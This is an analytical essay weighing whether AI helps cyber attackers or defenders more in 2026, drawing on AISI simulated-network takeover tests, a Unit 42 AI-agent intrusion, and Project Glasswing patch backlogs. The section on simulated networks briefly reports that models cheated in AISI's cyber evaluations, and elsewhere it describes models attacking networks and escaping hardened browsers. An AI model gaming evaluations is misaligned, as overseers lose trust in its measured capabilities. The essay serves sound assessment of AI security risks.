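In *AI Attack Slop*, Charles Herring, who works at the security vendor WitFoo, counts 115 attempted breaches of the company's network in one day, 16 of them by AI agents, and no successes. He credits ordinary defenses such as regular patching. The sample is too small to show that AI attacks are harmless. Even if one in a hundred AI attacks succeeded, all 16 would fail about 85% of the time. WitFoo was also still working on 17 of the 115 attempts when he wrote. Herring is more persuasive about money. He notes that two companies selling AI for security operations raised $140 million and $75 million, and he rejects their premise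 that AI attackers are too novel for existing defenses.

The research firm Forrester (2026) wrote that AI and "freshly funded marketing budgets" had crowded out familiar risks at the Black Hat conference in August, and that a big booth does not prove that a product is catching on. It also reported a study by the password company 1Password, in which only 26% of the software fixes written by language models fully solved the problem without changing the program's intended behavior. If that result is typical, writing fixes faster with AI will not by itself remove the remediation bottleneck.

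All of these critics also have something to sell or a reputation to build, so neither side's motives show who is right. Hutchins also accuses marketing departments of changing what researchers write. He says researchers have often told him they disagree with the conclusions published in their own articles. He gives no names, so nobody can check how common this is.

None of the four names DeGrippo or Security Copilot. DeGrippo emphasizes basic security measures much as they do, and the FBI's Brett Leatherman said her teams at Microsoft kept finding that attacks succeed where basic controls are missing. Hutchins's point about remediation does apply to Security Copilot as DeGrippo promoted it in 2024. It could help an analyst understand an attack, but a person still had to lock the account.

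## Does AI favor attackers?

In 2026 AI probably favors attackers against organizations that are slow to install security updates. Organizations that can scan and repair their own software quickly may be gaining just as much, but nobody has measured both sides' gains on a common scale.

Most of the people and companies that have taken a public position think AI is helping attackers more, though they disagree about whether attackers already had the advantage. Sam Rubin of Unit 42 said in August 2026 that frontier AI models had ended a period of relative balance, as Kapko reported. But in October 2025 the security technologist Bruce Schneier, Google's security chief Heather Adkins and the security specialist Gadi Evron wrote in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, that attackers had long had the advantage and that AI might make that advantage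 complete. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reached a similar view in *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026), mainly because patching flawed software is slow. By October 2026 Microsoft was also warning that AI had given attackers the advantage.

### The case for attackers

As Hutchins points out, an attacker needs only one way in. Suppose an organization learns of 100 serious flaws in its software in a year and has a 99% chance of fixing each one in time. There is still a 63% chance that at least one stays open too long. AI raises that chance by revealing more flaws. The argument holds only if the attacker can use the open flaw, and often they can't, because they can't reach the flawed program or they meet another barrier behind it.

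Attackers can also tolerate more mistakes than defenders. An AI agent that fails against 99 companies in 100 will still break into about ten if it tries 1,000, but a company would soon stop using a defensive agent that wrongly shut down one server in 100. Failed attempts are also cheap. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, runs long simulated attacks on a computer network. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the computing for one attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro. But this argument works best for criminals who don't care whom they hit, because a spy who wants one particular company's secrets may alert the company by failing.

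Patching gives attackers a third advantage. Once a software company releases a patch, attackers can study it to learn what was wrong with the old version, and AI makes that faster. Defenders have to test the patch, because a bad update can stop a business from working, and then install it on every affected machine. AI adds to the attackers' advantage here only if it speeds up attacks more than it speeds up testing and installation.

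Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also argue that AI agents could attack thousands of targets at once and adapt to each. Older automated attacks repeat the same steps against every target, so a single patch or detection rule can stop them all. The argument about AI agents is a forecast, and the researchers say that almost nothing is known yet about how to recognize such agents.

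### The case for defenders

Defenders can use the same AI to search their own code first, and nobody can exploit a flaw that the developers removed before release. Schneier, Adkins and Evron suggest that researchers might start by finding flaws faster, then companies might make the search routine, and later it might become a normal part of writing software. Eventually organizations might use AI to repair software they had bought, without waiting for the vendor. They call all of this speculation, and ask who would be liable if a customer's own patch broke something. The benefit to defenders also depends on somebody fixing the flaws that the AI finds.

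Defenders know their own systems and hold years of records that an intruder has never seen. For example, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's Mythos Preview model helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an attacker took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. An organization that keeps poor records or has lost track of its own servers has much less of this advantage.

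Getting in is also only the start of an attack. If an intruder needs 32 more steps and has a 1% chance of being caught at each, the attack succeeds about 72% of the time. If the chance of being caught rises to 5%, it succeeds only 19% of the time. Mittelsteadt and colleagues likewise conclude that even modest improvements in detection could sharply reduce attackers' success. This calculation assumes that the chance of being caught at each step is independent of the others and that somebody acts on the alarm in time. Hutchins doubts that many organizations can act that quickly.

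AI companies can give defenders their most capable models before anyone else. That helps only the defenders who get access, and only if they find and fix flaws before attackers have similar models.

### Unit 42's ten-hour case

In one of the real attacks behind Unit 42's claim of a shift, an attacker used AI agents to exploit 50 applications and other weaknesses at a customer in less than 10 hours. Rubin estimated the attack would have taken at least 10 days before AI.

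Cruz and colleagues apparently describe the same intrusion, but the details differ. They count more than 50 attack techniques, not 50 applications, and say the work would normally take people around two weeks. The agents mapped the network, searched the company's source code and took over some of its most powerful accounts. The attacker also had them leave behind an 80-page report on the company's security failings.

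The evidence that AI did the work is fairly good. The attacker said so during ransom negotiations, and the investigators found signs of several AI models working in parallel. The size of the speedup is much less certain. Ten days is 24 times as long as ten hours, but a person working eight hours a day would put in only 80 hours over ten days, which would make the agents about eight times as fast. Both of Unit 42's figures for human attackers are estimates, and no one can tell from one striking case how typical it is.

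Cruz and colleagues also say that the attacker did not need a previously unknown flaw or exceptional skill. This is alarming because it means less skilled attackers could do the same. It also suggests ordinary security measures could have blocked at least part of the attack.

The day before Rubin spoke, Unit 42 published a more reassuring finding. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (McBroom, 2026) examined 405 samples of malware that involved AI in some way, including code written by language models. Most came from researchers and security testers. Only 12 turned up on customers' computers running Palo Alto Networks' protection software, and the company's products blocked every sample directed at a customer. McBroom argues that existing tools still work because they look for suspicious behavior, and AI changes how people write malware but not what it does when it runs.

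The count leaves out any AI-written malware that nobody recognized as such. The finding is compatible with the ten-hour case, because an intruder who takes over powerful accounts can do a lot of damage with little or no malware.

### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI's main test is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The AI model starts with access to the network and has to take it over without help. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

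Later results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and from a joint assessment with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026).

| Model | Complete takeovers in 10 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 |
| Best publicly released closed model, as of August 2026 | 7 |
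| Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 1 |

People can use a closed model only through its developer, who can monitor and block them, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately. Kimi K3 was much less reliable than the best closed models, but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

The simulated network was an easy target. It had no defenders or security software, the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had built in a route to the goal. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. In May AISI said it was adding active defenses to its tests, but as of October 26 its blog listed no posts about results from a defended network. It also reported in July that it had found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations, which may have inflated some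 scores.

The tests may also understate what attackers could do. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on its simulations, found that models got further the more computing they used, with no sign of leveling off. Each doubling of computing brought roughly the same improvement, so a rich attacker could buy better results than AISI's budget allowed.

The tests are good evidence that attackers' tools are improving quickly. But they show little about whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, because nobody was defending the network, with or without AI.

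### Project Glasswing and the patching delay

Project Glasswing gave a head start with Mythos Preview to about 50 partners, which build and maintain some of the world's most important software. By May 22, 2026, they had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic did not say how many of these the partners had fixed.

Some partners fixed flaws quickly. Mozilla found and repaired 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found with an older model two versions earlier. Most were probably minor, since the Cloud Security Alliance notes that only three warranted entries in the main public catalog of software flaws.

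Anthropic also scanned open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. It publishes running totals of the flaws it has reported to the maintainers. Openwall (2026), an open-source security site, quoted the May totals, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November totals.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
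| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of flaws waiting for a patch tripled, even though the share that had been patched doubled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported six to seven new flaws for every one that maintainers patched. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

The true backlog of dangerous flaws could be smaller or larger than 4,458. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some are probably false alarms, and maintainers had little time to deal with the newest ones. But Claude models had found almost 38,000 possible flaws by November, and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them, confirming 94% as real. Even patched flaws remain a danger to people who haven't installed the patch.

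Anthropic keeps most details private until maintainers have had time to act, so its reports don't give attackers a list of targets. But others can find the same flaws independently. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

Garrity, who works for the security vendor VulnCheck, also questioned the figures. In September Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, while its detailed ledger listed only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. In June Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security) that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release.

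Their doubts are mostly about how many serious flaws Anthropic found, and the delay in fixing them is still a real problem. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an outside review of the public evidence, found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. If so, Mythos-class models may help attackers more than defenders in one respect, because attackers mostly want to exploit flaws, while defenders still have to fix them.

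Companies have a much easier time fixing their own code. Anthropic's business customers used another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, while open-source maintainers had patched only 97 of the flaws in Anthropic's reports by about the same date. The two groups were fixing different kinds of flaws, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But Anthropic's explanation is plausible: a company can change its own code at once, whereas an outsider who finds a flaw has to convince a busy volunteer to fix it.

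### Why the answer depends on the attack, the target and the date

AI helps with some parts of an attack more than others. The security company Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in cooperation with OpenAI and compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate rose from 27% to 59% in long, multi-stage attacks, but only from 51% to 52% on tasks that tested evasion. If real attacks follow the same pattern, AI is making intruders more capable faster than it is making them harder to detect, which favors defenders who watch their networks closely.

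The success of an AI attack also depends on the target, and strong defenses seem to make attacks much harder but not impossible. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and devices, compared with 34 for Sol. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. But Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. The two sets of tests used different targets and methods, and "hardened" has no fixed meaning.

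Organizations with little money or staff are in the worst position. The Cloud Security Alliance describes them as below the "Cyber Poverty Line", a term from the security expert Wendy Nather. Their risk can even rise when their suppliers fix more flaws. One Palo Alto Networks release during Project Glasswing contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Customers who installed them promptly were safer, but the rest were running software with many more flaws that attackers could learn about from the patches.

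The balance also changes over time, because attackers eventually get the models that defenders had first. AISI found in July that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap is wider for some skills. In a CAISI test using 41 known flaws in a browser component, Kimi K3 never turned a flaw into full control of the program, while the best models did so about 20 times.

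Safeguards on closed models can slow attackers down in the meantime. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests designed to trick it, up from 59% for Sol. But a determined attacker can keep trying, or wait for an open-weight model that has no effective safeguards.

Anthropic expects AI to make software far more secure in the long run, because developers will catch flaws before release. But it warns of a risky period first, while people find flaws faster than they patch them. How long that period lasts depends on how fast maintainers can write patches and how fast everyone else installs them. Some old devices no longer get patches, so they will stay at risk until their owners replace them.
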